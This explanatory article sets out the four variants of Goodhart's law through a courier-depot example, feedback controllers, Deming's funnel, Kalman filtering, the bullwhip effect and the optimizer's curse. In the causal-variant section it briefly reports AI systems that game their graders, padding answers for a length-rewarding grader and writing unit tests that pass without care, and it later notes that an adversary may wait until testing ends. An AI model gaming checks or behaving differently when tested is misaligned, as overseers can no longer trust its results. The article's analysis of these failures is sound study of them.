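# The four variants of Goodhart's law in control and routing systems

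## What are the four variants of Goodhart's law, and how can they be told apart?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone uses it to steer a system. In the version made famous by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, but it applies well outside economics, for instance to the sensor readings an automatic controller relies on and the travel times software uses to choose a route. In each case somebody wants one thing (the goal), measures another (the proxy) and acts on the measurement. The link between proxy and goal can fail in several ways, and a fix for one may not help with another.

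Goodhart's law came out of his work at the Bank of England, which had asked him to find out whether the British demand for money was predictable. In 1970 he reported a fairly stable relationship. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending, because if the relationship held, interest rates alone could control the money supply. The authorities made the change in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed troublesome. Broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, grew far faster in 1972–73 than the relationship predicted, while the relationship for narrow money held up. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that similar functions failed in most developed countries at the time, and that the worst failure was almost always in the indicator the central bank had chosen. He based a "jocular footnote" on this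 pattern for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

### Goal, proxy and threshold

Goodhart's sentence includes no explanation of why the regularity collapses. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, proposed in 2017 that there are "at least" four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave them a common notation. The designer of a system (the paper's word is "regulator") cares about a goal G, which assigns a number G(s) to every state s the system can be in. Since nobody knows G(s) completely, the designer acts on a proxy M(s), which is also a number for each state. In the simplest case, the designer permits only the states with M(s) ≥ c, where c is a chosen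 threshold, and optimises harder by raising c. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between M and G to collapse.

Proxies can also fail for reasons unrelated to optimisation, and those failures are not Goodhart effects. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes a house whose owner put new ovens against a kitchen wall with the thermostat mounted on the other side. When dinner was baking on a cold day, the thermostat read warm and the study froze. This was an ordinary measurement fault, because heat from the ovens, rather than optimisation, stopped the reading from reflecting the comfort of the house.

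A courier depot serves as the example for all four variants. Each morning its software compares possible rounds for each van and keeps the ones with the shortest estimated delivery time, while the depot's goal is a short actual delivery time. Let G be the minutes a round actually saves compared with the depot's old fixed timetable, and M the minutes the software estimates it will save, so that larger numbers are better. The example is invented, but researchers do work on such estimates. *Learning to Estimate Package Delivery Time* (2025) reviews several machine-learning models that predict the order in which couriers make their stops, which is also the basis for predicting when a parcel arrives.

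### Controllers and route optimisers

A feedback controller repeatedly measures a variable and acts to hold it at a set value. In the standard example, a household thermostat, a sensor measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat turns the furnace on when the temperature falls a little below the setting and off when it rises a little above. Engineers call what is being controlled the plant, and the device that acts on it (here the furnace) the actuator. A disturbance is an outside influence, such as a cold wind or an open door, that pushes the variable off its set value.

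A controller's gain is how strongly it reacts to a measured error. Boyd's lecture notes *Feedback control systems* give the example of a plate that an electric heater should bring to 150°F. Without feedback, the heater gets the power that would be right for a 70°F room, so if the room is at 65°F, the plate ends up 5 degrees too cold. With feedback, the heater gets k extra watts for every degree the plate falls short, where k is the gain. This divides the error by 1 + αk, where α is the number of degrees that one watt adds to the plate. For α = 1 and k = 10, the error drops from 5 degrees to 0.45 of a degree.

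A higher gain would shrink it further, but too much gain can make the system unstable. The textbook's example is a public-address system, which squeals when the amplifier is turned up too far because sound from the loudspeaker feeds back into the microphone. Feedback also lets sensor errors affect the output, whereas a heater on fixed power would be unaffected by them.

A route optimiser is software that picks the path with the lowest estimated total of some quantity, usually travel time. It treats the road network as a set of junctions joined by stretches of road, each with a travel time in minutes. The classic method, Dijkstra's algorithm, works outward from the starting point. It takes the nearest junction whose travel time is not yet fixed, fixes that time, updates the times to neighbouring junctions and repeats until it reaches the destination. *Fast Shortest Path Routing in Transportation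 Networks with Time-Dependent Road Speeds* (2014) adapts the method to speeds that change over the day, so that the travel time along a stretch depends on when the vehicle enters it. The speeds come from direct measurement or from counts of vehicle density. Many faster methods exist, and the survey *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) covers them for roads and public transport.

All of these methods minimise the *estimated* time, so even an algorithm that provably finds the best path on its map can still choose a slow route if a number on the map is wrong. The depot's software must also put dozens of stops in order, which is harder than finding one path, but it too ends by comparing estimated minutes.

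### The regressional variant

The simplest model is M = G + noise, where the noise is normally distributed and independent of the goal. A round can score well because it is quick or because the software underestimates its time, and the top-ranked rounds tend to benefit from both. So the depot's chosen round usually takes longer than forecast, even if the software is right on average across all rounds.

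How much longer depends on how noisy the estimates are. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems trained against an imperfect measure of quality, gives the formula for a normally distributed goal. If the noise averages zero, it reads:

E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[G]) · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

Suppose the depot's candidate rounds save nothing on average, their true savings have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The last fraction is then 100/125, or 0.8. A round with an estimated saving of 20 minutes will save 16 minutes on average.

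The depot should still pick that round. The fraction is always positive, so a higher estimate always means a higher expected saving. Garrabrant therefore considered the regressional variant by far the most benign of the four. It is also the one that nobody can avoid, because any inexact metric will diverge from the goal among the top scorers. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) identifies it with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to turn out worse than its estimate. Its example is a basketball team picked on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the team will disappoint anyone who expects that trend to hold in full for the players selected.

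### The extremal variant

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into states unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Demski and Garrabrant compare the regressional variant to interpolating within one's data and the extremal variant to extrapolating beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal variant in two.

In *model insufficiency*, the true relationship is the same everywhere, but the designer's version of it is too simple. The metric is M(s) = G(s) + G′(s), where G′ is an error that depends on the state and is small in the familiar region but larger outside it. Typically, the designer fits a curve with a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms hardly matter in the observed range, and selection then moves to states where they do matter. For example, the depot's estimator might learn from rounds of 15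 to 25 stops and allow three minutes for each stop. The search for savings then selects rounds of 45 stops in a full van, where the courier spends far longer finding each parcel.

In a *change of regime*, the relationship itself is different past some boundary:

- G = M + x, where M ≤ a
- G = M + y, where M > a

Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. Even a perfect model of wind speed within that layer would fail above it. For the depot, the boundary might be a legal limit on continuous driving. The rounds with the best estimates have no pauses, and a courier who reaches the limit must take a long break that no ordinary round contained. With a better-fitted curve, the depot might have foreseen the overfull van, but it could not have predicted the break from any amount of data on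 short rounds.

### The causal variant

Both variants so far need only selection, which means choosing among options by their proxy values without changing the options. The causal variant needs an intervention, in which the designer acts on the system in a way that changes or bypasses the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills. If enough windmills go up in one area, they slow the wind and the model no longer holds, even if it was originally accurate and free of uncertainty.

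They distinguish three subtypes by the place where the designer intervenes.

In the *shared cause* variant, some variable X drives both the goal G and the metric M, and the designer fixes X at its best value. Any remaining relationship between M and G comes from the error terms. At the depot, early departure shortens both the estimated and the real time, so the manager sends every van out at five in the morning. Deliveries do get faster. But departure time was the main reason short estimates went with quick rounds, and now that it no longer varies, the estimates are little help in telling which of two rounds is quicker.

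In the *intermediary* case, the goal G affects X, X affects the metric M, and the designer sets X directly. Suppose real delivery times reach the estimator through a log of scans at each door, and the manager replaces the log with a standard two minutes per stop. The estimates improve but the deliveries don't change, and from then on M and G are independent.

In *metric manipulation*, the designer sets M directly and changes nothing else, as when the manager takes ten minutes off every estimate. The feedback-control textbook includes an anecdote about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch overheated, and they got out just before it exploded.

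A mistake about what causes what does not by itself produce the causal variant. Manheim and Garrabrant list cases in which the designer overlooks a shared cause, an intermediary or another influence on the metric, but only selects and does not intervene. The overlooked factor either adds noise, which makes the regressional effect worse, or changes the relationship between metric and goal in some region, which makes the effect extremal. If the depot fails to notice that its estimates also depend on which clerk typed in the addresses, it will choose worse rounds, but its choice does not change how the estimates relate to the goal.

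Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of the causal variant, but later papers have supplied some. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* suggests answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, an automatic grader may learn to reward length, and a system trained against that grader will produce longer answers that are no better. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of unit tests, the small checks programmers write alongside their code. Tests usually accompany correct code because careful development produces both, but a language model asked to add tests can write passing ones without that care.

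### The adversarial variant

In the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals breaks the link between the metric and the designer's goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two broad situations. The agent may already have its own aims and exploit the designer's metric, or the designer may cause the problem by rewarding the agent according to the metric.

Their model of the first situation is named after *Campbell's law*, the social scientist Donald Campbell's warning that the more a social indicator is used in decisions, the more prone it is to corruption. The designer uses a metric M = G + X, where X is error. The agent has another goal, W, and learns which metric the designer has chosen. It then selects states for which the product N = W · X is high. If X averages zero, N does not predict W across all states. But the designer then keeps only states with high M, where X tends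 to be high too. Among those states, a high N goes with a high W, so the designer's selection serves the agent's goal.

Suppose self-employed drivers propose the rounds and the depot picks among them by estimated time. A driver who wants to finish near home proposes only rounds that end near there and that he knows will take longer than the estimator predicts. The depot picks the round with the shortest estimate, and he gets the round he wanted.

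The second situation produces cobra effects, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. An incentive changes the agent's goal from W to W + M. In a *normal cobra effect*, the agent finds a cause of M that the designer overlooked or assumed was constant, and changes it. If the depot pays a bonus for rounds with short estimates, drivers may discover that the software measures the distance to a pin on the map, and move the pins from back doors to the kerb. In a *non-causal cobra effect*, the agent only selects, without changing anything. Drivers on the same bonus pick the best-looking rounds from the list, which adds to the depot's own selection and makes the regressional and extremal effects worse.

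Goodhart has since modelled a case of this variant. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies a prediction rule fitted to clean data and then applied to people who can alter their own inputs at a known cost. The paper proposes judging each candidate rule, during fitting, by how it would perform after people altered their inputs in response to it.

### Selection and control

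The threshold model suits a route optimiser better than a thermostat, because a thermostat has no list of states to filter. Abram Demski argued in his 2019 essay *Selection vs Control* that "optimisation" covers two different things, selection and control.

A selection process can try any option, gets feedback on each, and outputs one at the end. Route-planning software, for example, may evaluate thousands of paths before the van moves. Evaluating a bad path takes a little computing time but does not make any other path worse. A control process has only one run. A thermostat cannot heat the room for an hour to test the result and then undo it. Each action changes the conditions for the next, and any time the room spends too hot or too cold counts toward how well the thermostat did.

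Many systems combine the two. Demski's example is a chess program, which has to play one game move by move but picks each move by searching through many possibilities. A satellite navigation device does the same when it recalculates the route during a journey. It can find a route that is excellent according to its map, and the journey can still go badly. Demski suspects that much of the confusion about optimisation comes from mixing up success within a model with success in the world.

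Demski was less sure where to draw the line between selection and control. Quality of feedback does not separate them, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. The rule that in control earlier choices alter later options also fails. In the "multi-armed bandit" problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds, and no pull changes the machines, yet every pull wins or loses real money. Demski thinks the distinction between computing in advance and acting live comes closest, but natural selection runs live and he still counts it as selection. He ended the essay "somewhat confused" and open to the idea that the two terms describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system.

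Pure selection doesn't change the options it chooses from, so it can produce regressional and extremal effects but not causal ones. A controller intervenes all the time, so the causal variant can arise at every step. Manheim has argued that this makes Goodhart effects in control fundamentally different.

### Telling the variants apart

Garrabrant's test for the causal variant is to sample instead of intervening. The depot can check its records for days when estimates happened to be short without anyone intervening. If deliveries were quick on those days but are not quick when the manager lowers the estimates, the intervention is the problem. If deliveries were slow on those days too, the intervention cannot be the whole explanation.

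To separate the extremal from the regressional variant, he imagined a goal G and a proxy M that follow a multivariate normal distribution. This distribution shows the regressional effect but not the extremal one, because higher M always brings higher expected G. The extremal effect appears when the distribution is cut off at a large circle, so that only points inside it are possible. If you draw a few points and keep the one with the highest M, it will probably have a good G as well. If you draw enough points, the one you keep will be at the edge of the circle, where M is at its maximum and G is close to zero, because the shape of the boundary now determines the result instead of the correlation.

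Majka and El-Mhamdi work out the normal case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal among options with M above a threshold m grows in proportion to m, without limit. When goal and error are independent, the constant of proportionality is the fraction in the regressional formula, 0.8 for the depot. The correlation between M and G among the surviving options falls to zero, because they all have nearly the same M. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "benign". A designer who watches only the correlation might abandon a proxy that is still useful.

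A falling goal is not enough to identify the extremal variant. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which M is still goal plus error, but very large errors are fairly common and tend to go with low values of the goal. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls towards its minimum, although the relationship between the variables stays the same. In the experiments reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, true quality rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The paper concludes that the cause was either noise of an unusual shape or another variant, most likely the extremal one. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* instead defines the extremal variant by its outcome, as the point past which more optimisation makes things worse. That point is easier to detect, but the definition groups together failures with different causes.

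The adversarial variant requires a second agent, so the depot can rule it out if nobody else can influence the estimates or the list of rounds. If somebody can, the depot can partly check for it by no longer telling drivers how it ranks rounds. If the effect disappears, the drivers probably caused it, because the agent in the Campbell model chooses only after learning the designer's metric.

The classification then depends on who counts as the designer. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a teacher who alters grades is a case of metric manipulation if the teacher is the regulator, and an adversarial case if the teacher is an agent working for the regulator. The worker with the thermometer under the tap can also be classified either way.

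The level of optimisation also hints at which variant is present. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the variants tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation gets stronger. They offer this only as a rough ordering; the depot manager who takes ten minutes off every estimate, for example, has hardly optimised at all. The ordering is useful as a warning that testing can miss the later variants, because an extremal failure can give no sign under weak optimisation and an adversary has reason to wait until the testing is over.

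Goodhart's own case fits both the causal and adversarial variants. He attributed a large part of the breakdown to the reform of 1971, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much more attractive interest rates. The authorities' intervention changed the relationship they relied on, which fits the causal variant. But the banks were seeking market share, and some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out loans and depositing the money straight back, which fits the adversarial variant. Garrabrant thought the adversarial variant was the main mechanism behind the original law. Both classifications can be correct because "adversarial" describes who broke the relationship, while the other three labels describe how it broke.

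## What does sensor noise do to a feedback controller?

A feedback controller acts on readings that all contain some measurement error. If a thermometer happens to read two degrees too high, a controller that uses that reading will make the room two degrees too cold. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law in a device that acts continuously. The harm depends on how strongly the controller reacts and how far the system would drift without control.

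### The funnel experiment

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming made the problem famous with a funnel and a marble. The funnel hangs from a stand above a sheet of paper with a target on it. Someone drops the marble through, marks where it comes to rest, and repeats this many times. According to Georgantzas and Orsini, in *Tampering Dynamics*, Deming credited the idea to Lloyd Nelson of the Nashua Corporation. There are four rules for what to do between drops:

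- Rule 1: leave the funnel aimed at the target.
- Rule 2: move the funnel from where it is now by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction.
- Rule 3: do the same, but measure the move from the target.
- Rule 4: put the funnel right above the spot where the last marble stopped.

Rule 2 doubles the variance, even though it sounds like common sense. Let f be the funnel's offset from the target along one axis, and let e be the marble's random roll, which averages zero and has variance s². The marble stops at f + e. Rule 2 then moves the funnel by −(f + e), which leaves it at −e. If the next roll is e′, the next marble stops at e′ − e. The two rolls are independent, so their variances add to 2s², compared with s² under Rule 1.

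Each marble after the first carries its own error plus the previous one with the sign reversed. A gentler correction adds less variance. Singer and Ben-Gal (2007), in *The Funnel Experiment*, study a rule that compensates for the average of the last two errors. By the same arithmetic, the variance under that rule is 1.5s². Rules 3 and 4 are worse than Rule 2 because their variance grows by another s² with every drop. Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment*, which simulates 1,000 drops under each rule, describes a bow-tie pattern for Rule 3 and a marble that wanders off the screen for Rule 4.

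Deming called such corrections "tampering", and the Deming Institute lists office examples, such as changing a quota to match current output. Georgantzas and Orsini give an example with a thermostat. Somebody walks into a conference room from the hallway, feels hot and turns the thermostat down. Somebody else arrives when the room is in the cool part of its cycle and turns it up. By the end of the day, the temperature has varied more than if everyone had left the thermostat alone.

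A ruler can measure the funnel's miss without sensor error, but the miss is still a noisy measurement of where the funnel points. Rule 2 corrects for the whole miss as if it were bad aim, although the aim was perfect before the first correction.

### MacGregor's reply

The lesson of the funnel does not hold everywhere, since feedback control is useful in systems such as thermostats. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* (1990), the chemical engineer John MacGregor agreed with Deming that active control can increase variance, but argued that such situations are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where control had produced excellent results for decades. As Singer and Ben-Gal summarise his argument, leaving the process alone is right only if the process is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour stays the same over time.

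Many processes drift. Kacker and Zhang, in *On-Line Process Control*, consider drift the usual condition of manufacturing and measurement. If the funnel's stand slowly slides across the table, the funnel needs correcting, because drops made under Rule 1 would eventually miss the paper.

Deming's warning still had a basis in factory experience. *EWMA and industrial applications to feedback adjustment and control* reports that Walter Shewhart developed the control chart after managers at a Western Electric plant noticed that adjustments often made matters worse. Workers there were reacting to noise, and the chart is a plot that helps workers tell real changes from chance variation. Most real systems have both noise and drift, so the practical problem is how much of each apparent error to correct.

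### One controller worked through

Take a device that can heat or cool a room and acts once a minute. Let x(t) be the true temperature minus the set temperature at minute t. The device sees only a reading y(t), and its action u(t) cancels a fraction k of that reading, where k is the gain:

- x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)
- y(t) = x(t) + v(t)
- u(t) = −k·y(t)

Here w, the disturbance that makes the room's temperature drift, has variance 1, and v, the sensor noise, has variance 4. Both average zero, and each value is independent of all the others. A typical drift is therefore one degree a minute, and a typical reading error is two degrees.

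Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives

x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t) − k·v(t) + w(t).

The three terms on the right are independent, so their variances add. Once the system has settled down, x has the same variance P from one minute to the next, which means that P = (1 − k)²P + 4k² + 1. Solving for P gives

P = (4k² + 1) / (k(2 − k)).

The 4k² in the numerator is sensor noise that the controller has fed into the room. Some values show how P depends on the gain:

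| Gain k | Variance of the true error | Typical error in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | grows by 1 every minute | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.47 | 2.34 |
| 0.2 | 3.22 | 1.80 |
| 0.39 | 2.56 | 1.60 |
| 0.7 | 3.25 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.24 |
| 1.5 | 13.33 | 3.65 |
| 2 | grows every minute | no limit |

With k = 1, which is Rule 2 of the funnel, the sensor's error replaces the old error. The variance is then 5, with 4 from the sensor and 1 from the new drift. With no correction, the temperature takes a random walk. P is smallest where its derivative is zero, which gives 4k² + k − 1 = 0 and k = (√17 − 1)/8, or about 0.39.

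Deming's and MacGregor's cases are the two extreme cases of this formula. Without drift, the 1 in the numerator becomes 0 and P = 4k/(2 − k), which falls as k approaches zero, so the best policy is to leave the system alone. With drift but a perfect sensor, P = 1/(k(2 − k)), and the best gain is 1.

*Statistical Control by Monitoring and Adjustment*, a 1996 book by George Box and Alberto Luceño, describes the same range with a single parameter θ. In their model, as summarised in *Process Management in a Non-Stationary World* (2013), θ = 1 is pure noise and θ = 0 is a pure random walk. The best fraction to correct is 1 − θ, and the room in the example corresponds to θ = 0.61. In the summary's simulation of a process with θ = 0.5, a gain of 0.2 did almost as well as the ideal 0.5. Similarly, any gain from 0.2 to 0.7 in the table keeps the variance within about 27 percent of the minimum, so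 an engineer can avoid most of the damage without knowing the noise very precisely.

### Acting on the expected state

The gain of 0.39 also comes out of a different calculation. The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, estimates the state of a system from noisy readings. It keeps a running estimate and the variance of that estimate's error. When a reading arrives, the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards it. For the room, that part is

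K = P / (P + 4),

where P is the error variance just before the reading and 4 is the sensor noise. The reading reduces the error variance to (1 − K)P, and then the next minute's drift adds 1. If P starts at 5, the following values are 3.22, 2.78, 2.64 and 2.59, and the sequence settles at 2.56. At that point K = 2.56/6.56, which is 0.39.

K is the same fraction as in the formula for the regressional variant. It was 0.8 at the courier depot and is 0.39 here, so when the sensor reads 5 degrees too warm, the room is on average about 2 degrees too warm. The controller should therefore cool the room by 2 degrees, instead of the 5 degrees that full correction would give.

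The two calculations agree because the controller cannot correct drift that has not happened yet. The best it can do is cancel the state it expects, given everything it has read. This is called certainty equivalence, in which the controller makes the best available forecast and then chooses the action that would bring that forecast to the target. The forecast generally depends on the whole history of readings and actions, but here the controller needs only the latest reading, because each action has already cancelled the previous estimate and the next estimate starts from zero.

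An engineer can also find the right gain from the controller's own log. Under full correction the readings have a variance of 9, and if the sensor accounts for 4 of that, the room accounts for 5, so the first estimate of the gain is 5/9, or 0.56. Using that gain lowers the room's variance to 2.78, which gives a new estimate of 0.41, and using that lowers the variance to 2.57. The engineer has to repeat the estimate because changing the gain changes the room's variance, and therefore its share of the variance in the readings.

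A simpler method is to try several gains and keep the one that makes the readings vary least. The variance of the readings equals the variance of the room temperature plus 4, so the same gain minimizes both. The controller acts on the error in each reading, but over a long run the proxy still ranks the gains correctly. This fits Garrabrant's view that the regressional variant is the most benign of the four. Some critics go further and doubt that an error that existed before anyone acted should count as Goodhart's law.

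### Conditions and remaining error

The rule is optimal under fairly strict assumptions. The system must be linear, so that twice the heating has twice the effect. The drift and the noise must each be unpredictable from their own past, and the engineer must know their variances. The penalty must be quadratic, so that an error of two degrees counts four times as much as an error of one. If the noise and drift are also normally distributed, no other rule does better; otherwise, a nonlinear rule might.

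Misjudging the amount of sensor noise often does little harm. If the engineer assumes a noise variance of 1 when it is really 4, the filter uses a gain of 0.62, and the variance of the room's temperature is 2.96 instead of the 2.56 that the correct assumption would give. A sensor that is always two degrees off is a more serious problem, because the controller will hold the room at the wrong temperature.

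If a degree too hot is much worse than a degree too cold, as with a vat of nitroglycerin, the controller should aim below the limit by a margin that grows with the remaining uncertainty. The example also assumes that adjustments cost nothing. *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control* (Kramer and Box, 1992) shows with simple examples that the best scheme depends on the disturbance, how the process responds and the costs. If every adjustment has a fixed cost, for instance because a machine must stop, it can be better to wait until the estimated error passes a threshold and then cancel it all at once.

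Even under ideal conditions, the room's variance stays at 2.56. Of this, 1 comes from drift that arrives after the controller has acted, which a perfect sensor would not remove. The other 1.56 is uncertainty about the current temperature that remains after the best use of the readings, and only a better sensor or more frequent readings would reduce it. The best gain does reduce the variance of the controller's heating and cooling actions, from 9 under full correction to 1.

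### A test in a polymer plant

*Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) describes how General Electric tried this approach in a plant that made a polymer resin in five reactors. Operators set the amount of catalyst for each batch, aiming for a viscosity of 100 on the plant's own scale. The viscosity wandered, partly because some material stayed in the reactor between batches and partly because the plant reused solvents. The laboratory's measurements also had some error. In the statistical model, the noise had a standard deviation of 1.22, and a separate study of the measurement error gave 1.2.

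The rule they derived keeps 80 percent of the previous catalyst adjustment and subtracts 0.4 gallons for every unit by which the last batch was too viscous. They estimated that a gallon adds 1.5 units, so the subtraction corrects about 60 percent of the latest error. The rule keeps only 80 percent of the old adjustment because deviations in this plant tended to fade over time, unlike those in the room example.

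For 106 batches from 1988, Vander Wiel and colleagues calculated what the viscosity would have been under different policies. The root mean square deviation from the target would have been 6.00 with a fixed amount of catalyst. The skilled operators had achieved 4.15. The new rule would have achieved 2.96, or 3.66 if every laboratory result had arrived one batch late.

These figures assume that the estimate of 1.5 units per gallon was correct. The later results from the running plant are more convincing. The actual deviation in a sample of 213 batches from 1989 was 3.48, even though the underlying process seemed to have become more variable. The standard deviation of viscosity eventually fell by 35 percent. Feedback accounts for only part of that drop, because the plant had also introduced a monitoring chart, which led engineers to a faulty valve and problems with heat transfer. Vander Wiel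 and colleagues see the two methods as complementary, since feedback compensates for predictable drift and the chart helps people find and remove causes of variation that should not be there.

### The bullwhip effect

Shops and warehouses face the same problem when they order stock. A retailer estimates average demand from sales that vary by chance, and bases its orders on that estimate. Its orders often vary more than its sales, and the wholesaler's orders to the manufacturer vary even more. Executives at Procter & Gamble named this the bullwhip effect after noticing that babies used nappies at a fairly constant rate while orders for Pampers varied widely.

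*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) works out how much of the effect comes from forecasting. The retailer in its model forecasts demand as the average demand over the last p periods. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to a target of L times the forecast, where L is the lead time. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a later book chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, defines L so that an order placed at the end of period t arrives at the start of period t + L.

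Suppose L is 2 weeks, p is 5 weeks and the retailer usually sells 100 crates a week. If it happens to sell 120 one week, the forecast rises from 100 to 104 and the target stock from 200 to 208. The retailer orders 120 crates to replace what it sold and 8 more to reach the new target, for a total of 128. Five weeks later the unusual week drops out of the average, the target falls by 8, and the retailer orders only 92. A chance increase of 20 crates in sales has produced one order that is 28 too high and a later one that is 8 too low.

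In general, each order equals (1 + L/p) times the latest demand minus L/p times the demand from p periods earlier. If demand is independent from one period to the next, the variances of the two parts add:

Var(orders) / Var(demand) = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

For L = 2 and p = 5 the ratio is 2.12, so orders have more than twice the variance of demand. Averaging over 10 weeks lowers the ratio to 1.48, and keeping the 5-week average but doubling the lead time to 4 weeks raises it to 3.88. The formula is exact if the retailer holds no safety stock beyond the multiple of the forecast. If the retailer adds safety stock based on its recent forecast errors, the formula becomes a lower bound, because the estimate of those errors is noisy too. The derivation assumes the retailer can return surplus stock for free, but simulations by Chen and colleagues indicate that this assumption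 makes little difference.

A retailer that never updated its target would reorder only what it had sold, and the bullwhip would disappear. This is Rule 1 of the funnel, and it has the same weakness, because the shelves would empty if demand really rose. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend smoother forecasts, especially where lead times are long, rather than giving up on forecasting. They also found that a retailer that allows for a steady trend in its forecasts will order more erratically, even if there is no trend, because it has to estimate one more quantity from noisy data.

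The amplification compounds along the chain. With three stages like the one in the example, each forecasting from the orders it receives, the ratio at the third stage is at least 2.12³, or about 9.5. If all three stages can see what customers buy, the ratio is about 6.3. Sharing the sales data reduces the amplification considerably, but some remains because every stage still reacts to chance variation in those sales.

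### Measured bullwhips

Company data show a weaker effect than these calculations might suggest. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied 4,689 public US companies from 1974 to 2008. At about two-thirds of the companies, purchases varied more than sales. The excess averaged 15.8 percent of the variance of demand, and it was a third smaller after 1994 than before.

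Company-wide totals can hide what happens to single products, because a high order for one product offsets a low order for another. Yao, Duan and Huo (2021), in *On empirically estimating bullwhip effects*, analysed daily records for 487 products at a large Chinese supermarket chain and found that combining the data across stores, products or longer periods lowered the measured bullwhip ratio. A manager at the chain's distribution centre had told them that he knew about the bullwhip effect but had never worried about it. They also review a study of 162 car models in which production was on average 2.2 times as variable as sales.

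More recent work suggests that shocks make the bullwhip effect worse. *Impact of COVID-19 on The Bullwhip Effect Across U.S. Industries* (Saricioglu, Erol Genevois and Cedolin, 2025) found that the pandemic significantly amplified it, though industries differed in their response. *deepbullwhip* (Arief, 2026) simulated a four-stage semiconductor supply chain in which the variance of orders grew 427-fold on average from one end to the other. But under the same ordering policy, the severity of the bullwhip differed by a factor of 155 between simulated demand and real semiconductor sales data. The formula explains the mechanism well but is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a particular industry.

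Noisy forecasts are only one cause of the bullwhip effect. Retailers also order in batches, stock up during price promotions and inflate their orders when they expect a shortage. Bray and Mendelson attribute 30 percent of the bullwhip they measured to changes in demand that companies knew about more than nine months ahead, a share that is hard to explain as a reaction to noise.

The cost of the bullwhip is less clear. Yao and colleagues found that products with a ratio one unit lower averaged $26 less inventory and 0.15 fewer days out of stock over a year. *The Bullwhip Effect and Stock Returns* (2025) covers about 7,200 listed companies from 1985 to 2018, and most of its estimates of the bullwhip's effect on share prices are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

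One reason may be that minimising the variance of orders is the wrong goal. Orders are like the controller's heating and cooling, and the stock level is like the room's temperature. Arief describes a policy of ordering only a fraction of what a company needs to reach its target stock, much like a gain below 1. This makes orders steadier, but the stock takes longer to recover after a change in demand. Bray and Mendelson show that if errors in the stock level are expensive enough compared with changes in production, the cheapest policy can still produce a bullwhip.

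## Why does the best-looking route take longer than predicted?

A route optimiser picks the lowest of many noisy estimates, so its chosen route, like the courier depot's chosen round, tends to take longer than predicted. This happens even though the optimiser does not feed measurement error back into the roads. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which is about business decisions. In their setting, an executive picks the project with the highest estimated value and later finds that it earned less than the analysts forecast.

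### Ten routes that all take 30 minutes

Suppose several routes all take 30 minutes, and the software estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 3 minutes. A single estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But the lowest of 3 estimates is too low by 2.5 minutes on average, the lowest of 10 by 4.6 minutes, and the lowest of 100 by 7.5 minutes. This is because the lowest of 3, 10 or 100 normal draws falls an average of 0.85, 1.54 or 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, and each standard deviation here is 3 minutes.

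The bias grows slowly with the number of routes compared because large errors are rare in a normal distribution. Going from 10 routes to 100 adds only about 3 minutes. Heavy-tailed errors and faults in the map can make the bias much larger.

A driver who picks the route with the shortest predicted time among ten such routes expects to arrive in about 25 minutes and takes 30. She has lost nothing by her choice, since every other route would have taken 30 minutes too. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the decision may be good even though the forecast is wrong. He notes that the winner's curse has a similar structure. When several builders bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

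The direction of the bias doesn't depend on the normal distribution. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof, which translates to travel times as follows. Let k be the chosen route and m the route that is truly fastest. The estimate for k is no higher than the estimate for m, because the software chose k. The true time of k is no lower than the true time of m, because m is the fastest. So

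true time of k − estimate for k ≥ true time of m − estimate for m.

If the estimate for m is unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the average delay on the left cannot be negative. It is zero only if the software is certain to pick the fastest route.

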